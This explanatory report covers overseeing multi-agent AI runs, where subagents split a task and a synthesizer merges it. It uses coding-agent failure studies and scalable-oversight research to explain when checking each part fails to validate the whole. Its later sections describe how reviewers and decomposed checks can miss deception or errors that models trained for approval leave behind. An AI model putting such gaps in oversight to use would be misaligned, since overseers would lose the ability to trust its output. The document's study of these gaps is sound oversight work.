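# Overseeing work split among parallel AI subagents and merged by a synthesizer

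## How work is split among subagents and merged

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a code runner and choosing each step based on the result of the last. Some systems run several agents on one task at the same time. A lead agent (also called the orchestrator or the main agent) divides the task and starts the other agents, called subagents. Each subagent works on one part in its own context (the text available to a model at one time), usually without access to the other parts. A synthesizer then combines the results into one output. The synthesizer is often the lead agent, but it can be a different agent or an ordinary program.

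Whoever relies on the output receives one document, produced through hundreds or thousands of steps that nobody watched. To judge whether the document is right and whether the agents did anything they should not have done, an overseer has to know how the agents turned the request into the merged text.

In a hypothetical case, a company has 40 supplier contracts, and its finance director wants to know what the company could owe under them in late-payment penalties, indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses), minimum purchases and exit fees. A lead agent gives five contracts to each of eight subagents, then merges their eight reports into one summary of liabilities. The director probably reads only the summary.

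### One run from request to answer

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an unusually full account of a working system. It covers Research, a feature that answers open-ended questions by searching the web and a user's own files.

At the start of a run, the lead agent analyses the user's query, chooses an approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context. The system cuts off any context that grows past 200,000 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one), so a plan kept only in the context could be lost. For the contracts, the plan sets out eight batches, one list of liability types and one format for the answers.

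Next, the lead agent writes each subagent a brief with the instructions and background for its part. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In the contract case, the lead agent might tell one subagent to read contracts 11 to 15, list every clause that could cost the company money, give the amount and any cap, and leave the other contracts alone. In most systems, the brief is all the subagent knows about the wider job. If the director mentioned earlier in the conversation that the company had just sold a subsidiary, the subagent won't know unless the lead agent passes it on. However, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also start a "forked subagent" that inherits the whole conversation.

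The subagents then work in parallel, each searching, evaluating what it found and searching again. In Research, the lead agent started three to five subagents at once, and each used three or more tools at once. This cut research time by up to 90% compared with Anthropic's early version, which searched sequentially. While a set of subagents ran, the lead agent waited and could not steer them. The subagents also could not coordinate with one another.

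Each subagent finishes by returning a report, usually much shorter than the record of what it did. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent looks up a customer's order, reads more than 2,000 tokens of history, and passes on the 50 to 100 that the main agent needs.

The lead agent reads the reports and decides whether they suffice. If not, it starts more subagents or changes the plan. Once they suffice, it writes the merged text. In Research, another agent then goes through the documents and the finished text and finds the place in a source that supports each claim. This provides part of the provenance an overseer would want, meaning a record that links each statement to the subagent and the source it came from. The provenance is only partial because the agent looks for support after the text is written, rather than recording which report each sentence came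 from.

### What the division buys, and when to do without it

In Anthropic's 2025 figures for Research, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. A single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many.

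On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance by itself, and it concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. So some of the 90.2% gain probably came from using more tokens, and any method that could use as many would have produced that part of the gain. Anthropic's answer is that a single context cannot hold that much work, so the task must be divided to use that many tokens. That seems right for a job too large for one context, but it is a weaker argument for dividing a small job.

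An agent that reads all 40 contracts in a single run still has the first one in its context when it reaches the last, and the quality of its work can fall as the context fills up. It may also stop early. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes an agent that dealt with only 35 of the 50 items in a security review.

Anthropic, however, advises starting with the simplest approach that works and adding agents only when the evidence supports it. The company has seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then find that a better prompt for one agent did as well. In its tests, multi-agent versions used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. They also often took longer overall, because the extra computation outweighed the time saved by working in parallel. Early versions of Research started 50 subagents for simple queries. Anthropic fixed this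 by adding rules of thumb to the lead agent's prompt: one agent for a plain fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. An overseer also has reason to avoid unneeded subagents, for example by using one agent for four short contracts, because each subagent adds a brief that can be wrong and a record that somebody may have to read.

### Split work and duplicate work

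The contract run is an example of split work, in which each subagent does a different part, so every part has to be right. In duplicate work, several subagents do the same part, and the system compares their answers or puts them to a vote. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, draws this distinction between two products of that year. Grok 4 Heavy ran several copies of a model on the same task, while Anthropic's Research gave each agent a different subtask. The /teamwork command in Antigravity, Google's coding environment, is a current example of duplicate work. *Antigravity* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, explains that several agents try solutions in parallel, and automatic checkers such as a test suite or a proof checker are used to find which ones work.

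Giving several subagents the same work can reveal errors the overseer wasn't looking for. If three subagents read contracts 1 to 5 and one reports a different exit fee, the overseer can see that something may be wrong. When the contracts are split up so that only one subagent reads those five, the overseer has no other report to compare with its own, and a wrong fee doesn't stand out.

Splitting and merging also produce errors that are not confined to any one report. Suppose contract 7 caps the company's liability to a supplier, and contract 31, a later agreement with the same supplier, lifts the cap. Different subagents read the two contracts and describe them correctly, but the summary still gives the wrong total. This is a cross-part error, which appears only when the parts are combined. If all eight subagents misread the same stock phrase because they run on the same model, or because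 the lead agent put the same mistake into all eight briefs, that is a shared-cause error. A synthesis loss is information that reached the synthesizer but is missing from the merged output, such as an exit fee that a subagent reported and the summary left out.

People who use crowdsourcing faced many of these problems earlier, with human workers. A requester splits a large job, such as labelling photographs or transcribing receipts, into small tasks, posts them on an online marketplace like Amazon Mechanical Turk, pays many strangers a little for each one and assembles the results. Requesters had to learn how to instruct workers who see only their own piece, how many people to ask the same question, and how to merge answers of uneven quality. Lead agents have to do the same things, so findings that depend on the structure of the work have a fair chance of carrying over. Findings that depend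 on the workers being human are less likely to, because people differ in knowledge and care, they tire, and some of them rush through tasks to earn more. Copies of one model don't tire or work for pay, but they are so similar that if one misreads something, another may well misread it too. Anthropic points out that agents with identical starting points can take quite different routes, with one searching three sources and another ten, but they still use the same model to interpret what they find.

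### Practice and scale in late 2026

Splitting work among subagents took Anthropic's engineers a special design in 2025, but it is now an ordinary feature of coding tools. Claude Code often starts subagents on its own, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent Codex starts them when the user asks or when a project's instruction file calls for it, while the highest setting in ChatGPT Work, Ultra, lets the model delegate unprompted. OpenAI advises users to begin with tasks that mostly involve reading, because agents that edit the same code at the same time can interfere with each other. The Context's *Kimi Code CLI's Subagents Turn Coding Agents Into a Structured Workflow* (2026) reports that Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes with subagents for coding, exploring and planning, each in an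 isolated context. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* introduces a second Antigravity command, in preview, that has named agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board. A verifier, which can be any agent, person or program that checks work it did not produce, checks the results.

The number of subagents in a run has also grown. Anthropic says Claude Code can now write a script, called a dynamic workflow, that runs up to 16 agents at once and up to 1,000 in a single run. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes a feature of the Kimi app that runs up to 300 subagents together. In one showcase job, which resembles the contract example, several subagents turned 40 PDF files into a 100-page literature review, each responsible for a chapter. In May, Google (2026) had Antigravity build a basic operating system from one prompt. The run used 93 subagents and 15,314 model calls, and would have cost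 $916.92 at list prices.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that found the answer. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that the flow stays smooth and others for a disproof, and encouraged them to try different approaches, so the run mixed split and duplicate work. Partway through, the researchers merged the groups' findings by using Codex to extract the most useful insights from each group and feeding them back as new prompts. The agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first one started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes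 alone. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports.

A person reading one of those messages a minute, day and night, would need a little over five years. Nobody had to read them all to check the proof, because another 17 hours of work translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the one mathematicians had asked about, but that statement is short. A computer can't check a summary of liabilities this way. A correct proof also doesn't show how the agents behaved while producing it. To oversee their behavior, OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation during the run.

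### What an overseer can look at

An overseer could inspect five kinds of material from a run: the plan, the briefs, the full record of what each subagent did, the reports, and the merged output. In the contract case, that means one plan, eight briefs, eight long records, eight reports, and one summary.

Some current products let users inspect nearly all of this. In the command-line version of Claude Code, users can see the planned phases and read the script before a workflow starts, depending on the permission settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, a progress view lists each agent's prompt, recent tool calls and result during and after the run. Codex lets users open and read a subagent's thread.

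Even so, most users probably see only the last of the five, the merged output. It appears without their asking, while seeing anything else takes a deliberate step, often for a run that went on in the background while the user did something else. Users can also tell Claude Code to stop asking for approval of a workflow they run often. A more basic reason is that keeping intermediate material out of sight is one of the main purposes of the design. Subagents return summaries so that the main conversation stays short and the model in it works well. As a result, the lead agent does not see the full records either. If the director asks it how it arrived at a figure, it answers from the subagents' reports. In a Claude Code workflow it has only the final answer to work from, because the script keeps the intermediate results.

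Whether a missing part is visible depends on how the system handles a failed subagent. Codex has an experimental mode that starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet and collects the results in a new spreadsheet. If a subagent quits without reporting, Codex marks its row with an error, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. In the sample script in Anthropic's workflow documentation, a failed agent returns an empty value, which the script drops. If the contract run had used a script like that and lost one subagent, the synthesizer would have received seven reports, and the director could have received a fluent summary of 35 contracts under a heading that gave the number as 40.

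## Errors made when the task is divided

A run can go wrong before any subagent starts. The lead agent may leave part of the job out of every brief, so no subagent does it, or write a brief that omits something the user asked for. It may assign two parts that have to fit together without specifying how. Or it may hide a dependency by sending two clauses that only make sense together to different subagents. A subagent can follow a faulty brief exactly and return a good report, so an overseer who reads only the reports will often miss these errors.

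### The pairs that nobody reads

In the contract run, dividing the work can hide connections between contracts, since any contract might change what another one means. Forty contracts form 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs. Each batch of five contains ten pairs, so the eight batches together contain 80. In the remaining 700 pairs, about 90% of the total, different subagents read the two contracts. If contract 31 lifts the liability cap in contract 7, and the lead agent formed its batches without looking at the contents, there is only about a one in ten chance that the same subagent reads both.

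Larger batches still leave many pairs of contracts split between subagents. Four subagents with ten contracts each leave 600 pairs split, and two with twenty each leave 400. Larger batches also bring back the problem that led the designer to divide the work. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) distinguishes errors by the worker model, which can grow faster than the length of its input, from errors caused by dependencies between chunks and errors made in merging. Larger chunks reduce dependency errors but increase the worker model's errors.

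The lead agent could instead give every pair of contracts to at least one subagent. It would keep the eight batches and start one subagent for each pair of batches, for a total of 28 subagents with ten contracts each. Seven subagents would then read each contract instead of one, and the run could still miss an override that can only be understood by reading three documents together.

A clause that lifts a cap is usually in a later agreement with the same supplier, so a solution that takes less work is for the lead agent to note each contract's supplier and date first, then batch the contracts by supplier. Most pairs in which one contract overrides the other will then end up in the same batch. A framework agreement that covers several suppliers would still be separated from some of the contracts it overrides.

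### Briefs that change the question

A brief can also be wrong about the part of the task it covers. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 lists of simple facts to look up, such as the release years of five books. In one arrangement, a single agent did all the searching. In another, a lead agent without web access had to pass the items to subagents running on the same model. The items didn't depend on one another, so the work was very easy to divide. Even so, the divided version was less accurate than the single agent in 21 of 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, and more accurate in ten.

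The gap was largest for facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. The single agent got 75% of these right and the divided version got 66%, while both got 77% of the older facts right. One reason is that the lead agents added guesses to their briefs. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a recent title was, it was right only 6% of the time.

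A single agent also puts wrong guesses into its searches, but it can notice the mismatch because it sees the results alongside the original question, whereas a subagent has only the brief. Newer models are trained on information about more recent books, but a company's private contracts are unlikely to be in any model's training data, so a lead agent that describes them before any agent has read them is also guessing.

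### Three coding agents with and without subagents

The fullest evidence on how divided work fails comes from programming. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 354 tasks to Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3). Each agent did each task twice under the same time limit, once with the option to start subagents and once without it. The 2,124 runs cost $20,780 at list prices.

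The tasks came from five benchmarks. Each task in SWE-bench Verified is to fix one problem in an existing program, often with a few dozen lines of code. The other four benchmarks have larger tasks: rewriting software in another language (RepoZero), building a package from a written description (NL2Repo), rebuilding a command-line program from its documentation and a working copy (ProgramBench), and taking a project through a long series of dependent changes (LoopsBench). The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent solved completely, first with subagents and then without.

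| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0 / 71.0 | 59.0 / 83.0 | 59.0 / 77.0 |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.7 / 40.0 | 26.7 / 42.7 | 38.7 / 37.3 |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 57.7 / 34.6 | 65.4 / 57.7 | 46.2 / 57.7 |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 25.0 / 21.4 | 21.4 / 7.1 | 25.0 / 25.0 |

Claude Code's score fell by 24 points on SWE-bench Verified and rose by 14.3 points on LoopsBench when it used subagents. The fall is the more reliable result, because the rise on LoopsBench amounts to four tasks out of 28. Across all five benchmarks, Claude Code solved 42 fewer tasks with subagents and Kimi Code solved 19 fewer, and both declines are statistically significant. Codex solved eight more, which could be chance.

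Subagents seemed more useful on larger jobs. Averaged over the three agents, the share of tests passed was 8.3 points lower with subagents on RepoZero, which has the smallest programs of the four larger benchmarks, and 4.3 points higher on LoopsBench, which has the largest. A small bug fix has little work to divide, so the agents probably spent effort on coordination in those tasks and gained little from it.

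Runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as runs without them, depending on the agent. They also took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. When an agent solved a task both with and without subagents, it finished sooner with them only 28% of the time.

### Where the runs failed

Li and colleagues also examined the full records of all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available, comparing each with the same agent's run without subagents. They found 804 coordination failures in 650 runs and sorted the failures into four categories.

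The largest category, with 267 instances (33.2%), covers shared files and environments. Agents overwrote each other's work or changed something others relied on. For example, two Claude Code subagents both put their test files in the folder /tmp/t1, and one unknowingly kept working with the other's files. Another 233 instances (29.0%) involve managing subagents that were already running, as when one failed and the lead agent neither restarted it nor took over its work. A further 229 (28.5%) involve dividing and assigning the work. The last 75 (9.3%) involve context that agents didn't receive or keep, for example because a brief was incomplete.

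The clearest case of a part left unassigned comes from Kimi Code, which had to rebuild a Python package called verifiers. It gave five subagents the parsers, the utilities, the documentation, the example environments and a mock client, but gave none of them the core module. One subagent reported that it couldn't test anything from end to end because classes were missing, yet the finished package still lacked the module and passed none of the official tests.

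In another Kimi Code run, the subagents produced all the parts, but the parts didn't match. One subagent wrote a function that returns file permissions as an integer, while the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755". The lead agent had given them separate files without fully specifying how the functions should behave. The combined code had nine failures in its first test, and the lead agent had to reconcile the parts.

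An omitted requirement can be harder to notice. In a third run, the user asked for a package to export its metadata, but the brief for that part left this out, and the subagent returned the relevant file unchanged. The package still passed every test, so only someone who compared the brief with the original request would have seen the problem.

These faults account for 44 of the 804 instances: 16 missing owners, 23 incomplete briefs and 5 missing agreements between agents. The count probably understates how common and how serious they are. An omission leaves little trace in a record, and a single missing owner can ruin a whole run, whereas a lead agent can often repair an overwritten file. Many of the 213 cases in which agents wrote to the same or related files at the same time also look like ownership problems, because a plan that gave each file one owner would have prevented them.

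Time limits account for a much larger share, 35% of the total. In 154 instances the lead agent used so much of its budget on parallel subagents that too little remained for critical work, and in 128 a subagent's run ended before its work was done. In one Kimi Code run, the task was to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing DNA sequences, in 40 minutes. The lead agent wrote the common code, and after 17.5 minutes it assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents. It then waited for all of them to return, assuming they had two hours. Two reported back, and the deadline stopped the other 18. Five of those 18 had already written code to the shared folder, but the lead agent had no chance to assemble or test anything. The resulting program lacked seqtk's main command for transforming sequences and passed 92 of 440 tests.

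Outside a benchmark, a user could often have let those 18 subagents finish, so the 35% may be too high for ordinary use. But users do set limits on time and spending, and a plan that puts off all assembly until the last subagent returns can reach any such limit with nothing assembled. Adding subagents doesn't reliably save time. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as lead agents. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time. The lead agents scored higher on dividing and delegating the work than on merging the results.

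How often parts that work alone fail together depends heavily on which tasks are tested. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) built tasks around real helper functions from Django, a web framework, so that one agent would change something another relied on. The combined code failed in 97% of runs. But in 834 runs based on pairs of changes that developers had actually merged into Django, only one failed this way. The developers had reviewed those changes before merging them, so they had probably already removed most of the conflicts. Freshly divided work hasn't had that review, and its failure rate could lie anywhere between the two figures. Telling an agent what the other had changed fixed 82% of the constructed runs, which suggests that missing information caused many of the failures.

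### How requesters divided work among people

Requesters on Mechanical Turk ran into these problems about fifteen years earlier. In *CrowdForge*, Smus describes a system of the same name that breaks complex jobs into three kinds of task. A partition task splits a problem into smaller ones, a map task solves one small piece, and a reduce task combines several results into one. To write an article about New York City, one worker drafted an outline, others each supplied one fact for a heading, and others turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph. Software joined the paragraphs. An article took 36 small tasks and cost $3.26 on average.

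Other workers rated the five articles made this way at 4.01 out of 5. They gave 3.75 to articles by single workers, who were each paid about as much as a whole group, and 3.95 to the Simple English Wikipedia entry. The first step was a weak point, though, because each outline came from one worker, and in one of the five articles a bad outline damaged everything that followed.

In a further experiment that tested a remedy, twenty workers each outlined an article about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, and twenty workers then each made a new outline from three of the originals. Raters comparing an original with a merged outline preferred the merged one 61% of the time, and the worst outlines disappeared. This suggests that AI agents should duplicate work at the planning stage, where one mistake affects every part, even when the rest of the job is split.

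Turkomatic, which Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann presented in 2012, had crowd workers plan the work themselves. A worker who received a task could either do it or split it into smaller tasks for others, much as a lead agent does today. Without supervision, their plans were only partly successful. Quality improved substantially when requesters monitored the plans as they developed and corrected them.

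A plan that is sound at the start can also stop fitting the work later. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied this in crowds with complex goals. According to 1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a reader's summary of their research, workers found better options as they worked, but the fixed workflow kept them from switching. One person could complete each step alone, which encouraged workers to focus on their own step and lose sight of the final product. Teams organised by role could talk and change course together. 1cademy's *Supporting Open-Ended Adaptation in Future Crowdsourcing Platforms* lists the researchers' advice, which was to let workers design the workflow for their own situation, revise it as they go and communicate more easily.

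Most subagents are in the same position as the workers in the fixed workflow. The subagent that noticed the missing classes in verifiers could report them, but it had no part in deciding who should write them. A brief could at least ask each subagent to name anything the plan seems to have overlooked, and the lead agent would then need time to act on the answers.

### Letting agents divide the work themselves

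A designer can go further and let the agents choose their own parts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares this with assigned division in a search for security flaws in open-source software. In the assigned version, each agent worked independently on a set section of the code. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum and received the same prompt and a list of 15 projects. They chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent ruled on whether each flaw was real and new.

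With both groups running Claude Mythos Preview, the assigned agents found 21 flaws and the self-directed agents found 266. Besides dividing the work differently, the self-directed agents used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the assigned agents, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories that the assigned agents were told to search. Counting only flaws inside those directories, the two methods used roughly similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

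Much of the difference therefore comes from the boundary that a person drew around the search. No agent was assigned the code outside the core directories, just as no Kimi Code subagent was assigned the core of verifiers. But the self-directed agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the assigned agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. An uneven search may be acceptable in a hunt for flaws, where every find is a gain. The finance director, however, needs all 40 contracts read, so an assignment that somebody can check is worth more than a high number of finds.

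Searching for flaws also suits self-directed agents because one agent's miss doesn't damage another's work. Anthropic had other groups of agents build a game, whose parts depend on each other, and the results were poor. In an early version, 18 of 30 agents created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. Two older models opened many changes and merged few of them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because their agents avoided each other's files. Only Sonnet 5's agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one as chief executive, did little to improve the games.

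### Checking the plan

A mistake in the plan is easiest to correct before the subagents start. The overseer, or a program, can first check coverage by listing everything the user asked for and finding the brief that contains each item. In CrowdForge's other test, a comparison of cars, one worker listed the criteria and another listed the cars. The two lists formed a table in which every empty cell became a task, which made gaps easy to see. For the contracts, the table would have 40 rows and four columns, one for each type of liability, and a program could confirm that each of the 160 cells has a subagent. A person would still have to check the columns, because the program would not detect a missing one, such as a column for money the company could owe when a contract renews automatically.

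When agents write to shared files, each file should have exactly one owner. *Relic* (2026) argues for explicit rules on who may modify what, when agents must synchronise their copies, and what evidence they need before merging. The final assembly also needs an owner. In two of the instances Li and colleagues recorded, nobody was assigned to combine the parts.

Parts that have to fit together also need an agreed interface, which states what each part will accept and return. *AECP* (2026) describes a way to enforce one. The subagent that will write a module first declares how other code can use it. Software validates the declaration and generates stubs, placeholders that let other subagents start building against the module before it exists. The software later compares the finished module with the latest declaration. If the declaration changes, every subagent that relies on it must review it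 again before finishing. One line stating that permissions are text would probably have prevented the integer mismatch. Interfaces take some time to write. The planner in *Meta-Agent* (2026), which specifies inputs, outputs and checks for every agent, took 198 seconds to plan a job for four agents.

A second model can review the plan as a whole. The critic in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) sees the task, the available tools and the plan. It approves the plan unless it finds a specific defect that a different plan would fix, a default chosen because models asked to find faults tend to find too many. Such a critic could notice that no subagent was assigned the core module. It would struggle much more to notice a hidden dependency, because a plan that lists contracts by number doesn't show that contract 31 amends contract 7.

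The lead agent can also write a test for each part while it plans, as in VeriMAP, discussed in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026). These tests check each subagent's output, so they don't detect when a subagent relied on information that another subagent had since changed. If the lead agent forgets a requirement, it presumably won't write a test for it either.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) proposes assume-guarantee specifications, which state what each agent assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. No method yet exists for verifying every kind of multi-agent system this way, but a lead agent could use the idea informally. The subagent that reads contract 7 would report the cap along with its assumption that no later agreement changes it. The lead agent would also ask every subagent, in its brief, to list the earlier agreements that its contracts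 amend. A program could then match the assumptions against the amendments and send contracts 7 and 31 to one subagent to read together.

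## Whether checking every part makes the whole correct

Even if the plan is sound, the finance director still has to decide whether to trust the findings about 40 contracts. Rereading every contract would defeat the purpose of the run, but the director could probably check one finding against one clause in a few minutes. Much of the hope that people can oversee work too large or too difficult for them depends on the idea that someone who can't judge a whole task may still be able to judge its parts.

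### The case for checking small parts

The idea predates today's subagents and comes from research on training models. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds up a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems.

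*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines a simple version of amplification, Amp(M), as a person answering a question with access to a model M. The person might divide the question, give M the pieces and combine its answers. Developers then train the model to imitate Amp(M), so that it can do alone what the person and the earlier model did together. The person uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the developers train it on those answers. In principle, the model could learn to handle questions far too hard for the person alone, while the person only divides questions and combines answers.

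Checking every part works only if people can do difficult thinking in small pieces. Ought, a research organisation, tested this with human participants in its work on factored cognition (2020), which means breaking cognitive work into steps that are each easier to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2021 work on summarising books, in which a model summarised passages and then summarised the summaries, with human feedback, as an early success on a realistic task.

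A lead agent usually divides work to save time or to fit it into the subagents' contexts, but an overseer can use the same division for checking. For the checks to establish that the whole is right, four things have to be true:

- The division is complete, so the parts together contain everything the answer depends on.
- A reviewer can judge each part alone.
- Each check is reliable.
- The combination is sound, so correct parts give a correct whole.

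If an overseer approves every part and the merged output is still wrong, at least one of these assumptions was false.

### When no part contains the real question

In a test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, broke each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. It passed the roughly one-fifth of subtasks with the lowest ratings to members of the public to judge, then combined all the answers into one.

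The method improved accuracy on some questions that split into independent parts, by 10 percentage points on factual searches, 18 on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 25 on questions about long texts. It brought no gain on three datasets about detecting deception. Those questions asked whether an AI was behaving suspiciously, but the model had divided up the topic of the conversation. For example, it turned a conversation about gardening into subtasks about gardening advice. People could answer every subtask correctly without considering whether the AI was being deceptive.

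The gains are weaker evidence than they appear. The test covered only 122 questions from eight datasets, and accuracy fell by 41.7 points on one dataset of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose most on the long texts, but the model passed just 0.5% of those subtasks to people, so human judgement can hardly explain the improvement. The failure on deception is more informative despite the small numbers, because its cause is clear and would also affect expert reviewers.

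The table of contracts and liability types used to check the lead agent's plan has the same limitation. It has no cell for questions such as whether one supplier has spread a large obligation across several small agreements. The director could add that question as a separate part, but whoever answered it would need to see all the contracts, so that part would be about as large as the original job.

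### Parts that mislead when read alone

Ought's experiment shows what can go wrong when reviewers see too little. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and rated how likely that step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

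The results cover 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly, accepting 10 of the true ones and one of the false ones. However, Ought chose the pass mark and how to combine judgements after seeing the data. Under another setting, the method accepted nine false claims.

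One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations offered in support called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". Both quotations were accurate, but the reviewer was mocking immature adults, one of whom had finished college. The evidence for their age was too scattered through the review for the second expert to fit it into a short quotation, so a judge who saw only the quotations had little chance of recognizing that the claim was false. Even more often, in eight of the nine cases, judges failed to notice that nothing they had seen supported part of the claim.

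An accurate quotation from a contract can easily mislead. A subagent might correctly quote a clause that limits liability to $100,000, while a definition 30 pages earlier excludes data breaches from "liability", so the limit doesn't cover them. A reviewer who only compares the quotation with the clause will approve it. Reading the entire contract would reveal the problem but take about as much work as the original task. The reviewer also can't tell from the quotation how much more of the contract to read.

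Some tasks require more knowledge than any one reviewer has, even if that person reads all the material. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a partial remedy that relies on experts who may be able to rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The protocol uses many such judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right. The estimate would help the director decide whether to use the system, but it wouldn't show whether this particular summary is correct.

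### The arithmetic of imperfect checks

Even if the division is complete and a reviewer can judge each contract alone, small error rates add up because every part has to be right. If a subagent gets each contract wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* contracts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% error rate and 40 contracts, that is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, so about 55% of summaries would be flawed.

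A reviewer who corrects a share *d* of the errors lowers the error rate per contract from *p* to *p*(1 − *d*). The table shows the effect on the whole summary.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Chance that at least one error remains |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 94% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

If a reviewer catches half the errors, the expected number falls from 0.8 to 0.4 per summary, but the chance of a flawed summary falls by less than half because some summaries had more than one error. To get that chance down to 5%, the reviewer has to catch about 94% of the errors.

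*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proves that the combined result of *n* parts is at most *n* times as likely to fail as one agent working on one part, or *n*(1 − *d*) times if a central reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors. For the contracts, these bounds are 40 and 20, while the exact ratios are about 28 and 17. The bounds are higher because they add up the separate chances of error, which counts a run with three errors three times. They are closer to the exact ratios when errors are rare. In the paper's example, three agents each write part of a software change, and each has a 10% chance of error. The combined change fails 27.1% of the time, against a bound of 30%. If a reviewer catches half the errors, it fails 14.3% of the time, against a bound of 15%.

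These ratios compare 40 contracts with one, so they don't measure the effect of dividing the work. A single agent that read all 40 with the same 2% error rate would also have a 55% chance of making at least one mistake. Most of the risk comes from the size of the job. Dividing it helps or hurts depending on whether subagents make fewer errors per contract and whether reviewers can catch more of them.

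The percentages also assume that errors are independent. If the subagents share a cause of error, such as a misleading line in every brief, fewer runs will contain an error, but those that do will contain many. The exact figures would then be too high. The bounds would still hold, because adding up separate chances doesn't require independence.

The hardest number to estimate is probably *d*. Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read, giving most false claims an average rating above 50%. Reviewers of AI work may do worse. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that training a model to win human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they don't. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors planted as a test might therefore catch far fewer of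 the model's own.

### True sentences in a false summary

Even perfect checks of the parts may not be enough. Suppose the director receives this summary: "Of the 40 contracts, 38 limit the company's liability to $50,000 or less. The largest exit fee is $120,000. The company has paid no penalties in the past five years." All three sentences are true, so a reviewer who compares each one with the contracts will approve them. The director would reasonably conclude that the company's total exposure is about $2 million. But the other two contracts don't limit its liability, and one of them makes the company responsible for any loss of a supplier's customer data.

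The false impression comes from which facts the summary includes and what a reader infers from them. To find the problem, a reviewer has to ask what the director would conclude from the whole text and then check that conclusion against the contracts, since checking more individual sentences won't help.

One of Ought's arguments had a similar flaw. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its charged reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. The claim didn't follow even if all of these were true, because the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap. The second expert could see it but couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review.

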